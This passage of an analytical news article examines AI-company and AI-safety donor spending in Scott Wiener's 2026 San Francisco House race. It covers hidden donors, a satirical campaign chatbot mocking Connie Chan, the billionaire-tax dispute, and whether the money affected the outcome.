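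Taken literally, the charge is wrong about the order of events. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Public First Action first gave money to Abundant Future in April 2026, too late to have bought either bill. Some donors clearly gave to Wiener because of the bills. On the day he launched his campaign, a LessWrong post titled *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* called him and Alex Bores "the two biggest legislative champions for AI safety" in the country. It also warned readers that political donations are public and could affect their careers.

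Wiener took money from the technology industry before he wrote AI bills. The industry supplied about 15 percent of the $1.1 million he raised for his state campaign fund in 2020, half as much as real estate did. But that was two years before ChatGPT, and the industry includes far more than AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $3,000 to Wiener's campaign, according to 48 Hills' *Wiener claims right-wing dark money is out to prevent him from winning* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so the gift is hard to read as payment for the bill.

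A more careful version of the charge concerns how Wiener would vote in the House. He may have to vote on a federal override of SB 53, and Public First Action opposes an override unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Wiener would have good reason to defend his own law even without the group's help, so a vote against an override would be weak evidence of the group's influence. A vote on which he and the group disagreed would be a better test.

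Wiener responded by pointing to his record. He often cited his AI bills as proof that he takes on corporations, and has said that he and his wealthiest donors "have agreements and disagreements", according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). His spokesman, Joe Arellano, told Gazetteer SF that Wiener "wrote the landmark AI safety laws" and would not be "learning on the job like Supervisor Chan". The bills are good evidence that he takes on OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all fought SB 1047, but weaker evidence in the case of Anthropic, which supported SB 53.

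Soon after the June primary, Wiener's campaign sent a fundraising email warning that "dark money interests" would spend whatever it took to stop him. By then, Public First Action, which keeps most of its donors secret, had put $500,000 into the super PAC backing him. Tim Redmond, the founder of the progressive news site 48 Hills, published the email and called its message false. Redmond is a long-standing critic of Wiener and disclosed that his daughter worked for Chan's campaign, but the email makes Wiener's position harder to defend even without Redmond's commentary.

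### The chatbot

Krager was responding to conniechan.ai, a satirical chatbot that Wiener's campaign had built with Anthropic's technology. The site introduced "Connie" as an AI trained to say no to everything. Visitors could type questions or click on subjects such as housing, public transit and police surveillance, and the bot would explain why nothing could be done. Someone had bought the web address on 16 June, two weeks after the primary. Arellano described the content as "100% Connie Chan's record" and said the campaign wanted to "lean into the AI craze overtaking the city".

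The chatbot is poor evidence that AI companies owned Wiener. The site's privacy policy lists Anthropic as a supplier, along with Amazon Web Services and Google Analytics, and campaigns normally pay their suppliers. Choosing Anthropic was still politically careless, because it gave Krager an opening. The privacy policy also told users not to type in anything sensitive and said that a few staff members reviewed conversations. Gazetteer SF found no such warning on the main page or in the chat window, which was awkward for a candidate known for a disclosure law.

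Most of the anger was about how the bot portrayed Chan, who was born in Hong Kong and moved to the United States at 13. Redmond reported in 48 Hills' *Wiener’s racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) that the bot described her accent as "so thick I can't understand myself". Krager objected to a man putting words in a woman's mouth. 48 Hills' *Wiener’s attacks on Chan backfire, badly* (2026) reported that when Chan opened her campaign headquarters, a television crew asked her only about the chatbot, and she answered that "mocking women and mocking the immigrant community is unacceptable".

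Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told Gazetteer SF that he had never seen a chatbot used in the city's politics. He thought that its novelty might attract news coverage, but that attack ads in general have very little effect on voters, "especially attack mailers". Abundant Future spent over half a million dollars on such mailers before the primary.

### Hidden donors

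Transformer, a publication whose main donor also funds AI safety work, published some of the sharpest criticism of Public First Action. In April it pointed out that the group listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while passing money from anonymous donors to super PACs. By contrast, Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a matter of general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of its super PACs, said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Transformer agreed that the practice is common in Washington, but this is a weak defence for a group that mainly demands more disclosure from companies. A better defence is that the two kinds of disclosure serve different purposes, since reports on AI models help the public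 judge dangerous technology and donor lists help it detect corruption. Transformer considered this argument and concluded that outsiders need information in both cases.

Leading the Future's openness also had limits. It funded Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Greg Brockman and his wife gave in a "personal capacity", which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the midterms. The AI search company Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Even so, voters could learn far more about who paid for Leading the Future's ads than about who paid for Public First Action's share of the campaign in San Francisco.

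The secrecy may have hurt Wiener too. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) described Anthropic as the nonprofit's only disclosed donor, so reporters tended to call the money Anthropic's. Gazetteer SF had to clarify that the $500,000 went to a super PAC supporting Wiener, and that his campaign had taken nothing directly from Anthropic or its PAC. If other people paid for the group's election work, as Anthropic's restrictions on its gifts imply, naming them would have been the simplest reply to Krager.

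### Anthropic's interests

Critics also suspect that Anthropic supports safety rules because they help its business. SB 53 required little new from the company, and the AI chip export controls Anthropic wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. But SB 53's heavier duties apply to Anthropic and not to startups, whereas the usual complaint is that big companies use regulation to keep small ones out.

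The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for stricter election-money laws, objects to AI money on both sides. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published on 29 September 2026, counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. The report names Anthropic as well as OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The group argues that all of them have a financial stake in how the government regulates AI and that their spending drowns out everyone else. It compares them to the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily on elections to fend off strict oversight.

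It calls for fuller disclosure, tougher enforcement of the rule that outside groups stay independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. Fuller disclosure would have revealed who provided the $3.5 million that Public First Action gave to help Wiener.

Anthropic's main public response has been that its money is for policy work, not elections. Michigan Public reported that this work includes resisting a federal freeze on state AI rules. So the Campaign Legal Center's phrase "an open effort to elect candidates" poorly describes Anthropic's own gifts, though the company could still be acting in its own interest.

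Safety donors describe their giving as a counterweight to the AI industry's. Cohen told Transformer that he was worried about the industry's political spending and wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can". The group's organisers told Axios that donations had surged in June because of a backlash against super PACs that attacked supporters of regulation. This defence fits New York, where Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores. In San Francisco there was apparently no such spending to counteract, at least by October, when Public First Action gave most of its money. The Campaign Legal Center would reply that a contest between two sets of rich donors still leaves ordinary voters out.

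### The billionaire tax

In May, The Intercept criticized a different kind of tech money. Wiener opposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires and a San Francisco tax on companies whose chief executives earn more than 100 times their median worker's pay. So did Chris Larsen of Ripple, who had given Abundant Future $100,000, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who had given it $25,000. Chan and Chakrabarti supported both taxes, and in a March poll, 72 percent of the state's Democratic voters backed the billionaire tax. SEIU California, one of the state's largest unions, withdrew its endorsement of Wiener over the issue.

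Wiener said California already relied too much on the unpredictable incomes of wealthy residents, and that a one-time tax was the wrong approach. He said he opposed the local tax because he did not want to disrupt the mayor's plan for economic recovery. Jeremy Mack, who runs the Phoenix Project, thought supporting the taxes would have been "political suicide" for Wiener, given his backers.

Wiener's record on similar taxes doesn't show whether Larsen and Tan influenced him. He opposed a local tax on big businesses in 2018 but supported an earlier version of the executive pay tax in 2020. Larsen and Tan had also backed his housing work for years, so any influence they had may have begun before Abundant Future. But Wiener was a minor part of Larsen's campaign against the taxes. Larsen and Ripple had put $13.2 million into fighting them, 132 times what Larsen had given Abundant Future, and voters,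 not Congress, would decide on them.

The donors' views on AI don't match their views on tax. Tan was angry about one of Wiener's AI bills, but Wiener sided with him on tax. Larsen said he supported candidates who promoted AI regulation, and planned to spend millions to help Bores. Public First Action's published agenda is about AI and doesn't explain Wiener's position on a billionaire tax. Wiener had many rich backers, as critics who group them all under "Big Tech" say, but those backers wanted different things from him.

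### The results

Wiener finished 11 points ahead of Chan in the 12-candidate primary, according to Ballotpedia's figures. He again led by 11 points when Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the general election, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026).

| | Wiener | Chan | Chakrabarti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, 2 June | 40.7% | 29.7% | nearly 15% (early count) |
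| General election, partial count on 4 November | 55.5% | 44.5% | out of the race |

The figure for Chakrabarti comes from *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026), a report from two days after the primary. Citywide, 271,520 people voted in June, nearly 51 percent of registered voters (San Francisco Department of Elections, 2026).

Wiener and Chan each gained 14.8 points between the June and November rounds. They split the other candidates' share equally, even though one of those candidates, Chakrabarti, had run to Wiener's left. Different people vote in each round, so this doesn't show how individual voters moved, but neither Pelosi's help for Chan nor Public First Action's $3 million for Wiener visibly changed the gap between them.

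Polls are an unreliable guide to how the race developed. In March, 48 Hills (2026) assumed Wiener was ahead. In mid-May, The Intercept described Chakrabarti as surging, but he finished a distant third. Chan did "way better than the polls suggested", according to 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026). In August, while discussing her campaign's claim that she was closing the gap, Gazetteer SF mentioned polling that had her within five points of Wiener, but it didn't name a sponsor. Wiener's lead in November was about twice that. Late spending could explain the difference, but so could a poll that overstated Chan's support.

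Labour unions supplied all the outside money for Chan in the primary, according to 48 Hills. They had trouble raising it. Mission Local reported in May that most local unions have no federal PAC of their own and had to persuade their national organisations, which did not know Chan well, to pay for a House race. EDW Action and SF Solidarity PAC, Chakrabarti's group, also supported her. Over the whole race, Zhou and Gilman counted $5 million in spending in support of Chan and at least $18 million in support of Wiener.

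### Whether AI money changed the outcome

Public First Action's $3.5 million and the AI employees' $312,000 together equal about 21 percent of that $18 million. Without that money, Wiener's side would still have had about $14 million, nearly three times as much as Chan's. Zhou and Gilman credited his victory to his long record in office and early start as well as to money.

In the primary, Abundant Future's mailers and ads painted Chakrabarti as an outsider to the city, according to The Intercept. Wiener came first by a wide margin and would almost certainly have reached the general election without them. At most, they helped decide whom he would face. If they hurt Chakrabarti, they also helped Chan, but Pelosi endorsed Chan about two weeks before the vote, which could also explain why Chan beat him. Chakrabarti put nearly $10 million into his own campaign, but heavy spending was not enough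 to win over voters.

The $3 million gift could have mattered more, because it paid for a larger effort in a two-person race. But it became public only on 13 October, about a week after California began mailing ballots. Wiener's lead was also large. About one in ten of his voters would have had to choose Chan instead to reverse the result as it stood on 4 November. Waldron (2026), in *Maps*, found that he won by high margins in parts of the city where many people voted. Late ads may have raised turnout there, but he could equally have been popular in those places already.

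National polls are little help in judging whether voters in this race cared about AI. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup finding that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, but people can hold that view without basing their vote for a House candidate on it. Chan told Mission Local in April that she was "skeptical" about AI and wanted to limit job losses from it, so a voter worried about AI could have voted for either her or Wiener.

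Results from other races don't isolate the effect of the money either. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office after the New York primary reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. But groups that want allies in Congress have good reason to back likely winners, as Wiener was. Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections in late June and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money. To measure the effect, researchers would need a comparison of similar candidates with and without AI money, or surveys of the same San Francisco voters before and after the October ads.
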